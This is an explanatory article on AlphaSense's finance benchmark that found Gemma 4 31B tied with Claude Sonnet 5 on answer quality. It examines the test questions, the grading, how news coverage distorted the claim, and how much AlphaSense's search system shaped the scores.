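# AlphaSense's finding that Gemma 4 31B matches Claude Sonnet 5 on finance tasks

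## The published result and the two models

Gemma 4 31B is a language model that Google released in April 2026 for anyone to download and run. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, runs only on computers that Anthropic or its licensed partners control. On 5 August 2026 the market-research company AlphaSense published a test of nine language models on 245 questions about companies and markets. Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 5 got the same score for answer quality, and Gemma cost about one-fortieth as much per question. Whether this result holds outside the test depends a good deal on the software around the models and on how the grading worked. If it does hold, a firm that buys thousands of such answers could save most of the bill by switching from Claude to Gemma.

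AlphaSense sells a research platform to investors, banks and corporate strategists. The platform includes a library of more than 500 million business documents (broker research, earnings calls, interviews with industry experts, company filings and news), a search engine for that library, and AI agents that use both. In a press release of 27 August, AlphaSense (2026) reported 7,800 customers and annual recurring revenue of more than $700 million. The platform runs on other companies' language models as well as AlphaSense's own software, so its staff test each major model release to decide which model to use for each task.

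Chris Ackerson, who heads product development for search and AI at AlphaSense, and Daniel Campos, an engineer who works on language models and search, published *Frontier AI Models Need Frontier Context* in August 2026. It argues that answer quality in finance research is now limited by the material the model gets to read, not by the model's intelligence. AlphaSense sells that material. The tie between Gemma and Sonnet 5 is a side result, the last of four remarks about particular models near the top of the article.

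The full ranking includes both open-weight and proprietary models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own or rented hardware. Customers can use a proprietary model only through its maker or the maker's licensed partners.

| Model | Type | Relative answer quality | Remark in the article, condensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proprietary | 1.73 | Best quality, good balance with cost |
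| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 1.60 | Solid baseline |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proprietary | 1.46 | Fetches too much; dearest per question |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 1.44 | Cheap tokens, but many of them |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Proprietary | 1.34 | Solid, but expensive beside the alternatives |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | 1.34 | Sonnet 5 quality at about one-fortieth of the cost |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 1.31 | Competitive open-weight option |
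| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Proprietary | 1.30 | Fast and light |
| Inkling | Open-weight | 1.29 | Promising base for further training |

The scores are medians from a July 2026 run. AlphaSense scaled them so that the vector-search baseline, a simpler system that finds passages only by similarity of meaning, scores 1.0. A score of 1.34 is therefore about a third better than the baseline. All nine models used AlphaSense's own search system, so the table has no results for Gemma or Sonnet 5 with other search methods.

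Gemma and Sonnet 5 share fifth place, well below the top model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Five of the nine models, including these two, scored between 1.29 and 1.34. Another of the five is Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller Anthropic model. Sonnet 5 did not do especially well on this test, and Gemma was one of several cheaper models that matched or nearly matched it.

### Gemma 4 31B

The "31B" stands for 31 billion parameters, the numerical values that make up the model and are adjusted in training. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists the exact count as 30.7 billion, in 60 layers. The model is dense, meaning it uses all of those parameters to process every token. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that language models read and write, and providers also charge by the token.

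Gemma 4 also comes as a mixture of experts, the alternative to a dense design. This sibling model has 25.2 billion parameters. For each token, it uses 8 of 128 blocks of parameters, called "experts", plus one block that is always active. Because it uses only 3.8 billion parameters per token, it runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model. AlphaSense tested the dense model, which is slower but beats the sibling on every test for which Google DeepMind gives both results.

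Gemma 4 31B is still small enough to run on modest hardware. Google states in its launch post, *Gemma 4*, that the uncompressed weights fit on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model's 30.7 billion parameters take up about 61 gigabytes. Compressed versions run on consumer graphics cards. The model is licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it, including commercially, without paying Google. Users can therefore choose whichever provider runs Gemma fastest or most cheaply. AlphaSense chose hardware from the chip company Cerebras, and Ackerson and Campos write that the model runs 10 to 20 times faster on it.

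Gemma 4 31B's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, is 256K tokens. *Gemma 4 31B IT* (2026), a page by the testing firm Vals AI, gives the release date as 2 April 2026 and lists the context window as 262k, which is the same size, since 256 times 1,024 is 262,144. Gemma's designers mixed two kinds of layer to reduce the computing resources needed for long inputs. In one kind, each token draws only on a window of 1,024 tokens around its position; in the other, it can draw on all the text so far. The final layer is always of the second kind.

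Gemma 4 also has an optional reasoning mode, which Google calls thinking. When a short marker at the start of the instructions switches it on, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. This often helps on hard questions, and it always uses more tokens.

Google has not replaced the model since. Google DeepMind's documentation site, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still presented Gemma 4 as the current generation in late November 2026. At the start of December, the company released CellGemma, a model that predicts how cells respond to drugs and is also built on Gemma 4 (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*).

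### Claude Sonnet 5

Anthropic sells its Claude models in tiers, which from cheapest to most expensive are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and, since 2026, Fable. Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June 2026. Anthropic made it the default model on the free plan and on Pro, the basic paid plan, and said in the launch post that its performance was close to that of Opus 4.8 at a lower price. The two were further apart on AlphaSense's questions, where Opus 4.8 scored 1.60 and Sonnet 5 scored 1.34. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic based its comparison on other tests, including coding, web research and operating a computer. But AlphaSense's scores do suggest that this task or this harness suited Sonnet 5 less well.

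Sonnet 5 has a context window of 1 million tokens, about four times Gemma's, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Sonnet 5*. The difference may have mattered little in AlphaSense's set-up, because the search system is designed to give the model a short selection of good passages instead of a large number of documents. Sonnet 5 also reasons before it answers, and users can set how much with an "effort" control, which is high by default. Ackerson and Campos do not report which effort level they used for Sonnet 5, or whether they ran Gemma with thinking on. Both settings affect quality and cost, so someone repeating the comparison could find a different gap in either.

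Unlike Gemma 4, Sonnet 5 has a successor. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September 2026 at the same price per token. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model costs up to 30% less per task, because it needs fewer tokens for the same work, and that it does far better on a coding test. Anthropic now lists Sonnet 5 as a "legacy" model, which customers can use until at least 30 June 2027. The other Claude models in AlphaSense's table also have newer versions. AlphaSense had not yet seen Sonnet 5.5, so its result does not compare the Gemma and Sonnet models that are current in December 2026.

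### One question, from search to graded answer

Ackerson and Campos print 14 sample questions, written to resemble their customers' questions, and work through the grading of one. In it, an analyst asks in shorthand for commentary on same-store sales at seven American restaurant companies, including McDonald's, Starbucks and Domino's. (Same-store sales growth excludes newly opened restaurants, so it shows whether existing ones are selling more.) The analyst wants one line per company for the second quarter of 2026 and one for the full year, "so 14 line total".

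Neither model could answer this from its training data, which end in January 2025 for Gemma and January 2026 for Sonnet 5. The Domino's earnings call in the worked example took place on 8 July 2026. A separate step, called retrieval, has to find the documents and give the model the relevant passages.

Before any model starts, AlphaSense generates a rubric, a list of weighted requirements for the question, and freezes it. The harness, which is the software around the model, then plans the searches, gives the model its tools and controls what the model can read. For this question, it has to turn seven stock tickers and two time periods into usable searches, and tickers can be ambiguous. "QSR" is the ticker of Restaurant Brands International, the owner of Burger King, but it is also the industry's usual abbreviation for "quick-service restaurant", so a search for the letters alone will bring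 up articles about the whole industry.

The searches go to AlphaSense Search, the company's own system, which ranks documents by relevance, date and the authority of the source. For a sales figure, an earnings call transcript should rank above a news item that mentions the same number. The system returns its scores with the passages to help the model decide whether to search again or stop. Ackerson and Campos consider this decision a weak point of current models. Some stop as soon as they have last quarter's numbers, and others keep looking for a report that does not exist yet. Each extra round adds passages for the model to read, and AlphaSense counts those tokens, as well as the answer's, in the cost of the question.

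After the model has written its 14 lines, model judges, which are language models that assess other models' output, grade both the passages that the search found and the answer that the model wrote, using a separate rubric for each. The worked example comes from the grading of the passages. It has 11 requirements, including one for each of the seven companies and one for using primary documents from the right weeks. For Domino's, a line from the July call that puts American same-store sales growth at 3.1% in the second quarter earns full credit for both the company and the source. A broker's note that mentions improving sales without a figure earns half the credit for the company and none for the source. A remark that demand for pizza was "solid through the spring" earns no credit and incurs a penalty for vagueness.

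The judges likewise grade the answer against its own rubric. AlphaSense then expresses the results relative to those of the vector-search baseline and reports each model's median. That median is 1.34 for both Gemma and Sonnet 5, and it reflects the search system and the judges as well as the model.

### How the claim travelled

The original article states its result in two ways. In the opening summary, Ackerson and Campos write that Gemma 4 delivers "the same performance" as Sonnet 5 at a fortieth of the cost. Beside the table further down, they claim only that Gemma matches Sonnet 5 "on answer quality", and they give the cost ratio as "roughly" 40. Their advice is more cautious than either version. They call Gemma good enough for many tasks and recommend having a stronger model delegate parts of a job to it.

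The broad version of AlphaSense's result spread. On 20 August 2026, Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, on Google's blog, that downloads of Gemma models had passed one billion, up from 400 million at the launch of Gemma 4 in April. The next day, Google's Gemma account repeated AlphaSense's result in a post that, as quoted in the press, mentions neither AlphaSense's search system nor finance. Without those two conditions, a result about one search product and one kind of work reads like a general comparison of two models. Ackerson and Campos had used the table to argue that the choice of model matters less than the search system, but Google used the same numbers to recommend a model.

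In its coverage, the Japanese technology site Gigazine changed the description again by calling the quality score "accuracy". Accuracy normally means the share of answers that are correct, which cannot be higher than 1. The quality score is a ratio between two grades, so it can be higher than 1, as the score of 1.34 is, and the grades allow for partial credit. Someone who reads "equal accuracy" will assume that Gemma gets a figure wrong no more often than Sonnet 5 does. That may be true, but the published score does not establish it.

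The number 40 also appears in a second claim, which could be mistaken for confirmation of the first. *世界上最有价值的见解并未写在公开网页上*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports a podcast interview in which Ackerson spoke of costs up to 40 times lower, with quality above that of the leading models. He was describing search models that AlphaSense trains for itself, not Gemma. The August article presents that saving as an objective for a model the company was still training, whereas AlphaSense had measured the saving with Gemma.

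## What the finance questions asked for

The finance tasks in AlphaSense's test are written questions about a company, industry or market, which a model has to answer from business documents. The answer is text, sometimes with a table. Analysts and bankers would call this research, which is only part of their work. None of the published samples involves building a valuation model, reconciling accounts or making slides.

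*FinSearchComp*, by Hu, Jiao and colleagues, uses a narrower definition in its test of financial search. Its 635 questions, which 70 finance professionals helped to prepare, involve fetching figures that change quickly, looking up simple historical facts, and carrying out more complex historical investigations. AlphaSense's questions include this sort of work, but most also leave the model to judge what belongs in the answer.

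### How AlphaSense classified the questions

Before running any model, Ackerson and Campos classified each of the 245 questions by the customer's purpose, the main skill involved, the form of the answer and the depth of reasoning.

| Classification | Groups and number of questions |
|---|---|
| Use case | Company research 53; financial data and modelling 42; earnings and events 24; general or other 24; deals and due diligence 17; sectors, industries and the economy 15; competitors and markets 14; expert and primary research 14; screening 14; regulation and policy 13; monitoring of companies and coming events 13 |
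| Capability | Fact lookup 64; exhaustive retrieval 41; document transformation 38; qualitative synthesis 34; causal reasoning 28; multi-hop workflows 18; standing monitoring 8; forecasting 7; numerical reasoning, comparison and other 7 |
| Answer shape | Numeric metric 87; other or qualitative 47; list 34; causal 32; forecast 21; event date 14; definition 10 |
| Reasoning depth | Open synthesis 163; multi-hop 62; pinpoint 11; agentic action 9 |

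The article does not define these labels, though the samples make most of them fairly clear. Two-thirds of the questions are open synthesis, in which no single document contains the full answer, so the model has to gather and weigh material. One sample is about smart electricity meters in India and requires the market size, price history, unit economics, competitive position and a game theory analysis. Another quarter of the questions are multi-hop, which normally means the model has to combine several findings or use one to decide what to look for next. The nine "agentic action" questions are harder to interpret because none of the samples carries that label.

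AlphaSense classified 64 questions as fact lookups but only 11 questions as pinpoint depth, so at least 53 of the lookups required more than finding one line in one document.

Many of the questions have numeric answers, but few mainly test calculation. The largest answer group has 87 questions that ask for a numeric metric such as revenue, while only seven questions are in the skill group that includes numerical reasoning and comparison. AlphaSense therefore classed at least 80 of the 87 as mainly testing something else, presumably finding a figure that a company or broker had already calculated. Similarly, 21 answers are forecasts, but only seven questions have forecasting as their main skill. The other forecast questions probably ask what brokers or companies expect.

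The test is therefore much better evidence about finding and combining information than about arithmetic. Only seven of the 245 questions tested calculation, so the median would hardly change even if Gemma were much worse or better at it than Sonnet 5.

### Three sample questions

One of the shortest samples, "Can you find the operating lease commitments for KHC as of q1 2026", takes two filings to answer. KHC is the ticker of the food company Kraft Heinz, and the commitments are rent it has already agreed to pay. Kraft Heinz's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its filing for the quarter that ended on 28 March, has no table of operating lease payments. Kraft Heinz reports there only that its contractual obligations have not changed materially since its last annual report. The model has to go back to that report, where the note *Leases* lists future operating lease payments of $629 million as of 27 December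 2025. A careful answer would give this figure with its date and add that the company reported no material change in the following quarter.

The two filings also contain several wrong figures that look right. The annual report lists a liability of $553 million, which is the same $629 million minus interest. It also lists $188 million of payments on finance leases, a separate category in the accounts, and about $210 million for leases that have not started. The most tempting wrong figure is $625 million, which appears in the quarterly filing in a note with "Commitments" in its title. It is the expected construction cost of a distribution centre that Kraft Heinz will lease from late 2027. The company will not determine whether this is an operating lease until the lease begins. The figure is within 1% of the right one, so a rough check would not catch the mistake.

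In another sample, the analyst wants a table of companies with oral GLP-1 and amylin drugs in clinical trials. GLP-1 and amylin are hormones that reduce appetite, and drugs that imitate them can treat obesity. The table needs eight columns, including market value, 2025 revenue, the revenue analysts expect in 2028, and the stage of the lead drug. For private companies, the analyst wants the latest valuation or funding round, with its date.

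First, the model has to find every company that belongs in the table. Large ones such as Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk are easy to find, but small private companies may appear only in a funding announcement or a conference abstract. The columns need different sources, since a document about a drug trial is unlikely to contain a revenue forecast for 2028. One column is enterprise value, which is roughly the market value of a company's shares plus its debt minus its cash. The model may have to calculate this itself, using figures from about the same date.

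The request is also ambiguous. "Oral" might apply to the amylin drugs too or only to the GLP-1 drugs, and the analyst might want companies with either type or only those with both. The private valuations should go in the "final column", but the last column listed is therapeutic area, so the table may need a ninth column. The most serious error would probably be leaving out a company, because the reader couldn't tell from the table that one was missing.

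The third sample is a preview of second-quarter results at Pandora, the Danish jewellery maker. The analyst wants the consensus (the typical analyst forecast) for organic revenue growth in total and in the United States, Italy, the rest of Europe and China. The preview should also include each recent broker's estimate, rating and price target, and investors' main disagreements.

The question starts with the wrong reporting date, 22 July 2026. Pandora's *Financial calendar* lists 13 August, and Pandora (2026) published the results on 12 August. A model that relies on the date in the question may waste searches on results that don't exist, or present first-quarter figures as the new ones. Ackerson and Campos do not mention the error, so it could be a deliberate trap or a slip.

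Some of the forecasts are easy to find, because Pandora posts the estimates it has collected on a public page, *Consensus estimates*. The regional split is harder, because the summary of Pandora's *Interim Financial Report Q1 2026* (2026) divides growth into North America, Asia-Pacific, Latin America, and a combined region of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If the forecasts follow the same regions, the model has to explain that they do not match the analyst's. Only fragments of what the broker notes would cover are available on the open web. Euronext's *Pandora CEO says new jewellery collections drive growth*, a news story published after the results, includes a Citi analyst's doubts about metal prices and consumers. According to the story, analysts had expected growth of 2%, and Pandora achieved 3%.

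One point of disagreement, the effect of silver prices on profit margins, takes some reasoning. Pandora's first-quarter report uses a market price of $82 an ounce to estimate the damage to margins in 2027, but the company had already fixed the price of 95–100% of its silver for 2026 at around $32. A model that applied the market price to second-quarter margins would predict far too large a fall.

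### Dates, sources and messy wording

Ackerson and Campos attribute most of the difficulty to two things. The first is that most questions state or imply a date, with phrases such as "latest" or "as of July 2026", and the right answer changes too fast for a model to have memorised it. One sample question asks for the effective US tariff on wind turbine parts from Vietnam as of July 2026. On 20 February 2026, according to Kraft Heinz's filing, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs the government had imposed under an emergency-powers law, and the government announced a 10% global tariff under a different law. Gemma or Sonnet 5 could give an outdated rate if it answered from memory.

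Implied dates are easier to miss. *The Library You Can't Crawl* (Campos and Schwartz, 2026), a follow-up study from AlphaSense, discusses a question about why vehicle-carrying ships have used the Panama Canal more often for "about 18 months". A system with only web search based its answer on a shipping company's 2023 update, which was on topic but came more than a year before the increase began.

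Questions that ask for the "latest" information make the test harder to repeat because the answers in December may differ from those in July. An outside team would need AlphaSense's document library as it stood in July to reproduce the scores.

Many questions are also difficult because they restrict the sources. One instruction allows only expert transcripts, official company figures and reports from top-tier brokers, so the right number from a news article would not be acceptable. Campos and Schwartz estimate that 41% of the evidence the questions need is broker research and transcripts of expert calls, which are not available on the open web. Regulatory filings make up 22%, company press releases 15%, and the rest is earnings calls, news and investor presentations.

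Some finance research depends less on licensed material. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test by another AI company, Samaya, has 220 public questions and covers several of the same use cases, from company research to screening. Public data support every grading requirement, and Samaya attributes 39% of the requirements to filings with the US securities regulator. AlphaSense's questions reflect the needs of customers who pay for broker notes and expert interviews, and an analyst who works mainly from public filings would ask for a different mix of material.

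AlphaSense also deliberately made the wording messy, with typos, tickers instead of company names, mixed languages and contradictory instructions. In a question about Boeing and Airbus, the analyst excludes reports from before 15 May 2026 but also wants news on the first quarter, which both companies had discussed on earnings calls before that date. AlphaSense's system kept three earlier documents because they covered the first quarter, and Campos and Schwartz treat this as the right choice. A model that strictly applied the date limit would have missed the main sources for the quarter. Another question asks for price increases at logistics companies, sorted into direct-to-consumer, wholesale and franchise sales. Those categories suit a clothing brand better than a freight company, so the model has to infer what the analyst meant.

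### Finance work outside the test

Much other finance work produces something other than a written answer. A discounted cash flow model, for example, is a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's cash flows and converts them into a value today. Building it requires choosing assumptions and linking many formulas, and one wrong cell reference can ruin the valuation even if every input is correct. Reconciling accounts means matching two sets of records, such as a company's ledger and its bank statements, and explaining every difference. The records are private, so skill at searching published documents helps little.

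AlphaSense has separate products for some of this work. *Introducing AlphaSense for PowerPoint and Excel* (Pietro, 2026) describes assistants that build valuation and merger models from a firm's own templates, update existing spreadsheets without breaking the formulas, and revise pitch books, the slide decks that banks use to win business. The classifications of the 245 questions have no category for working spreadsheets or slides. The 42 questions under "Financial data and modelling" are probably mostly requests like the Kraft Heinz one, in which an analyst needs a figure to put into a model rather than the model itself.

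Ackerson and Campos write that planning, deep multi-step reasoning, coding, data analysis, and making spreadsheets and slides will stay on frontier models, the most capable ones available, rather than move to Gemma. They also give a reason to expect models to rank differently on these tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.8 on the research questions, yet they call it a great model for making slides. The tie between Gemma and Sonnet 5 is therefore weak evidence about how the two would compare at making spreadsheets.

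### What AlphaSense has not published

AlphaSense has published only the 14 synthetic samples, not the 245 questions that produced the scores, though Ackerson and Campos say the company will release datasets in future. The size of the set is also slightly unclear. The use-case table adds up to 243 and the other three tables to 245, while Campos and Schwartz refer to "the same 241 queries". Four missing questions wouldn't change a median much, but readers can't tell which ones are missing or why.

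Errors in the questions could matter more. In *Finance AI benchmarks are misleading*, The Agentic Analyst examined two published finance tests. In one, 2.2% of the answers were wrong, mostly through slips such as transposed digits. In the other, 12% of the public questions had problems, including reference answers that contradicted their own inputs. A former hedge fund analyst could find these errors because the questions and answers were public. Nobody outside AlphaSense can check its 245 questions this way. If the wrong date in the Pandora sample was a slip, the real set may contain similar errors.

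## How much the search system contributed

The score of 1.34 that Gemma and Sonnet 5 share partly measures the search system's contribution, because the baseline did not use AlphaSense Search. Ackerson and Campos published enough to estimate that contribution for one model, Claude Opus 4.8, but not for Gemma or Sonnet 5.

### Vector search, step by step

Vector search requires preparing the documents before anyone asks a question. Software first cuts each one into passages. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used passages of up to 1,024 tokens and started a new one every 768 tokens. Neighbouring passages overlap, so a sentence near a boundary keeps its context in at least one of them. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers train these models to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings.

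When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector too. The software compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p*, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom cancels out their lengths, so only their directions count. A score near 1 means the question and the passage are about much the same thing. The software sorts the passages by score and gives the model the best few. The model reads them and, if it needs to, searches again with a new query.

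This method can find passages that share no words with the question. A search for "same-store sales" might turn up a paragraph about "like-for-like growth". But the formula doesn't include a passage's date or author. Ackerson and Campos point out that an earnings call transcript, a broker's preview, a news article and a quarterly filing all get similar scores, although an analyst would treat them very differently.

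### What AlphaSense Search adds

AlphaSense has not published a technical description of its search system. The closest thing to one is *MCP in Production* (Ackerson, 2026), an article about ways of connecting models to company data. It recommends interpreting the documents before any question arrives. Software classifies each document by type and splits it accordingly. It divides an earnings call by speaker and by question-and-answer pair, and keeps each footnote in a filing whole. It also identifies which companies a passage is about, marks standard wording and groups near-duplicates. When a question comes in, the system combines keyword search with vector search and filters the results by attributes such as date and document type.

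Ackerson concedes that someone has to keep maintaining the software as sources change and that the index always lags a little behind them. He recommends querying the source directly for live data, such as today's sales figures.

AlphaSense Search returns scores, so a model that gets only weak or old results can conclude that a better document probably doesn't exist. With plain vector search, the model has to work this out from the passages.

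### Why models search badly

According to Ackerson and Campos, models that do their own searching fail in three ways: they write poor queries, rank sources badly, and misjudge when to stop. Other researchers have found versions of all three.

Company names and fiscal periods cause many of the bad queries. In a question, "JP Morgan" may mean the company the analyst is asking about or the broker whose research the analyst wants. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked models for 500 figures from the database of Daloopa, a financial data company that employs them both. Claude Opus 4.5 performed best but got 46 wrong, 29 of them because it confused the period. The database contributed to these errors because it labels the year from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022, while the model treated it as 2023, and the tool's description didn't explain the convention.

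The best evidence on ranking comes from news questions. In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI tested six models with web search on questions about each day's BBC reports. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports that 39% of the errors were plain retrieval failures. In another 33%, the model found a source on the right topic but with different details from those the question asked about. Vector search is prone to this second error because it matches by topic.

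Models can stop searching too early or too late. When Kim and Huang gave Claude Opus 4.5 only web search, it often found relevant information and then kept searching until it ran out of time or declined to answer. They reported a rate of 55%, compared with less than 1% for Google's model. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, gave several models the same keyword search and 830 hard research questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 used its tools 41 times per question and got 55% right, Claude Opus 4.7 used them 9 times and got 70%, and GPT-5.5 used them 19 times and got 83%. In the cases they examined where GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 tended to drop a wrong guess and return to the original clues, whereas Opus 4.7 often kept searching for more about the wrong guess.

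The clearest case in AlphaSense's own test is Claude Opus 5, which scored 1.46, about 9% below the older Opus 4.8, and cost about five times as much per question. Ackerson and Campos blame over-fetching. They say Opus 5 made more searches, filled its context with more text and wrote worse answers from it. They don't publish the number of searches, so outsiders can't rule out other causes, such as a harness that suits the older model better.

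Opus 5 did this despite having AlphaSense Search and its scores. Better search evidently reduces the problem for some models but leaves much of it for others. Sonnet 5 may have had a milder form of the problem, which would help explain its modest score, but the article doesn't cover how Sonnet 5 or Gemma searched.

### From 1.7:1 to 2.1:1

To separate the contributions of search, model and harness, Ackerson and Campos report how often the judges preferred each of several systems to the baseline. A preference ratio of *r*:1 means the system won *r*/(*r* + 1) of the comparisons, excluding any ties.

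| System compared with the baseline | What differs from the baseline | Preference ratio | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 with AlphaSense Search | Search | 1.7:1 | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with AlphaSense Search | Search and model | 1.8:1 | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with AlphaSense Search and the full harness | Search, model and harness | 2.1:1 | 68% |

If search made no difference, Opus 4.8 would win half the time. Changing the search system raised its share by 13 percentage points. Moving to the best model in the test then added about one point, and the full harness added between three and four. (Sending each type of task to a different model raises the ratio further, to 2.8:1.)

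The article's introduction overstates the search system's contribution. It says that judges preferred answers based on AlphaSense Search by more than 2:1 with everything else held equal, but the system that achieved 2.1:1 also had a different model and a better harness. When only the search system differed, the ratio was 1.7:1. A firm that kept its model and bought only the search system should therefore expect judges to prefer the new answers about 63% of the time, which is still a substantial improvement.

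The 1.7:1 figure may also leave out part of what AlphaSense Search contributes, because Ackerson and Campos count passing search scores to the model as part of the harness, along with planning and query writing. If so, the benefit of those scores appears in the step from 1.8:1 to 2.1:1, and the first step mainly measures the quality of the results themselves.

The smaller steps are uncertain. If each of the 245 questions produced one verdict, the difference between 1.7:1 and 1.8:1 is three or four questions. With a sample of that size, the 63% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The sample is large enough to be confident that the search system helped, but not that GPT-5.6 Sol improved on Opus 4.8 in this comparison. The order of the steps may also matter, because AlphaSense changed the search system first, and a better model might have added more if it had still been working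 with poor search.

### Gemma with good search, Opus with bad

Ackerson and Campos call Opus 4.8 the "baseline model", so the baseline with a score of 1.0 appears to be Opus 4.8 with vector search. If so, Gemma scored a third higher than a much stronger model because Gemma had the better search system.

Opus 4.8 scored 1.0 with vector search and 1.60 with AlphaSense Search, a gain of 60%. Gemma scored 1.34 with AlphaSense Search, 16% lower than Opus 4.8 with the same search system. Part of the 60% gain may come from the harness, since the article describes the scores as results of a "harness run" without saying which parts of the harness each model had. Even so, a user of Opus 4.8 with plain vector search would apparently get better answers to these questions by switching to Gemma, a small open-weight model, with AlphaSense Search.

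This comparison does not help anyone choose between Gemma and Sonnet 5, because Ackerson and Campos report no result for either model with vector search. To find out whether the two match in general, AlphaSense would need to run both with at least one other search system. Sonnet 5 might be better than Gemma at writing queries and sorting through poor results, in which case AlphaSense Search would have removed its main advantage. Gemma might equally be the better searcher. The tie therefore applies only with AlphaSense Search, and a firm with a different search system would have to test both models again.

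### The August follow-up

On 20 August, Campos and Schwartz published a second test that varied only the search system. They ran 241 of the questions through one unnamed model with each of four set-ups: vector search over AlphaSense's documents, the full AlphaSense system over the same documents, and two commercial web search services.

The full system produced 82% more "citable" answers than vector search. Campos and Schwartz call an answer citable if an analyst would be willing to cite its sources. They fail an answer to a time-sensitive question if its evidence is stale, however well it reads. Dates account for much of the gap. Only 12% of the documents vector search found were less than 90 days old, compared with 65% for the full system. About half of the documents vector search found were at least 18 months old.

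Web search did worst, costing 2.2 times as much and producing 3.6 times fewer citable answers. About 80% of what it found came from the lowest class of source, and primary sources made up less than 7% of one provider's results and 10% of the other's. Between a third and a half of the documents had no date. Web search returns short extracts, and the model tried to open the full page for only 3–5% of them. Nearly half of those attempts failed. The web runs were done about three weeks after AlphaSense collected the questions, which may have put web search at a small disadvantage.

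Campos and Schwartz conclude that a good search system adds more than owning the documents does. This holds if the gains are measured as differences, but not if they are measured as ratios. If the web figure is relative to the full system, web search produces about 0.5 citable answers for every 1.0 from vector search and 1.8 from the full system. Going from the web to AlphaSense's documents then adds 0.5, and improving the search adds a further 0.8. As ratios, the documents double the number of citable answers, while the better search multiplies it by 1.8. The two contributions are probably of similar importance.

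The web also had some information that AlphaSense did not. Either source could meet half of the requirements that the questions stated outright, and only the web could meet another 26%. These included facts from local news, trade blogs and private companies that file no accounts. This finding goes against AlphaSense's interest. The company's product does use web results in about 8% of real queries.

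### Other tests that changed the search system

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful public experiment for the missing comparison because it reports results for several models with two search systems each. It pairs 830 questions, which Hsu and colleagues later used, with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. The weaker search system was BM25, a standard keyword formula that scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The stronger one was vector search with the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

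| Model | Correct with keyword search | Correct with vector search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.7% |

Every model improved with the better search system, and the two Claude models more than doubled their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 3.5 points ahead of Opus 4 with keyword search but 7.5 points behind it with vector search, an 11-point swing that is too large to be luck over 830 questions. Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied with keyword search and were 3 points apart with vector search, though a gap that small could be chance. These models are more than a year old, but their results show that a tie between Gemma and Sonnet 5 with one search system does not guarantee a tie with another.

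Very good search can also hide differences between models. When Chen and colleagues gave two models all the documents they needed, GPT-4.1 got 93% of the questions right and the small open-weight model Qwen3-32B got 83%. When the models had to find the documents themselves using vector search, they scored 35% and 10%. Qwen3-32B could read the evidence nearly as well as GPT-4.1 but was much worse at finding it, partly because it searched less than once per question on average.

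Kim and Huang found something similar in finance. With reasoning switched on and access to Daloopa's data tools, the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 89% and 91%. With web search alone, they scored 20%, 71% and 69%. Part of that spread arose because Claude's web search returned only short extracts, while the other two could open whole pages. Still, the three systems would have looked interchangeable from the first set of scores alone.

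AlphaSense Search may have evened out the scores of Gemma and Sonnet 5, but it did not make all models equal. Scores with the same search system still ranged from 1.29 to 1.73. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma still scored differently with the better search, so a real difference between Gemma and Sonnet 5 could also have shown up.

Vuong and colleagues tested whether a good search system can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one, as seems to have happened with Gemma and Opus 4.8. They gave the same models the same passages and changed the harness. Their own harness, CORE, starts with vector search, uses a second model to re-rank the results, and gives the main model only the most relevant snippet from each passage. The main model can then ask for more of the surrounding text. On BrowseComp-Plus, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.1% with CORE, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% with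 the weakest of the three harnesses. On a set of questions about Wikipedia, the smaller model again scored higher, 34% to 30%.

The result reversed on the largest collection, which has 553 million documents, roughly as many as AlphaSense's library. There, Qwen3.8-27B with CORE answered 20 of 57 questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 with its weakest harness answered 29. GPT-5.4 also beat Qwen3.8-27B on all three sets when both used CORE. So a better search system can make up for a weaker model, but not reliably.

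Vuong and colleagues also measured how much CORE adds to plain vector search, using an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The model's accuracy was 63% with vector search alone. Adding re-ranking and snippets raised it to 71%, and adding the tools for managing context raised it to 80%. Like AlphaSense, they were testing their own design, but they used public questions with known answers. Their result makes it more plausible that AlphaSense's extra layers also produce a real gain.

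### AlphaSense's stake in the result

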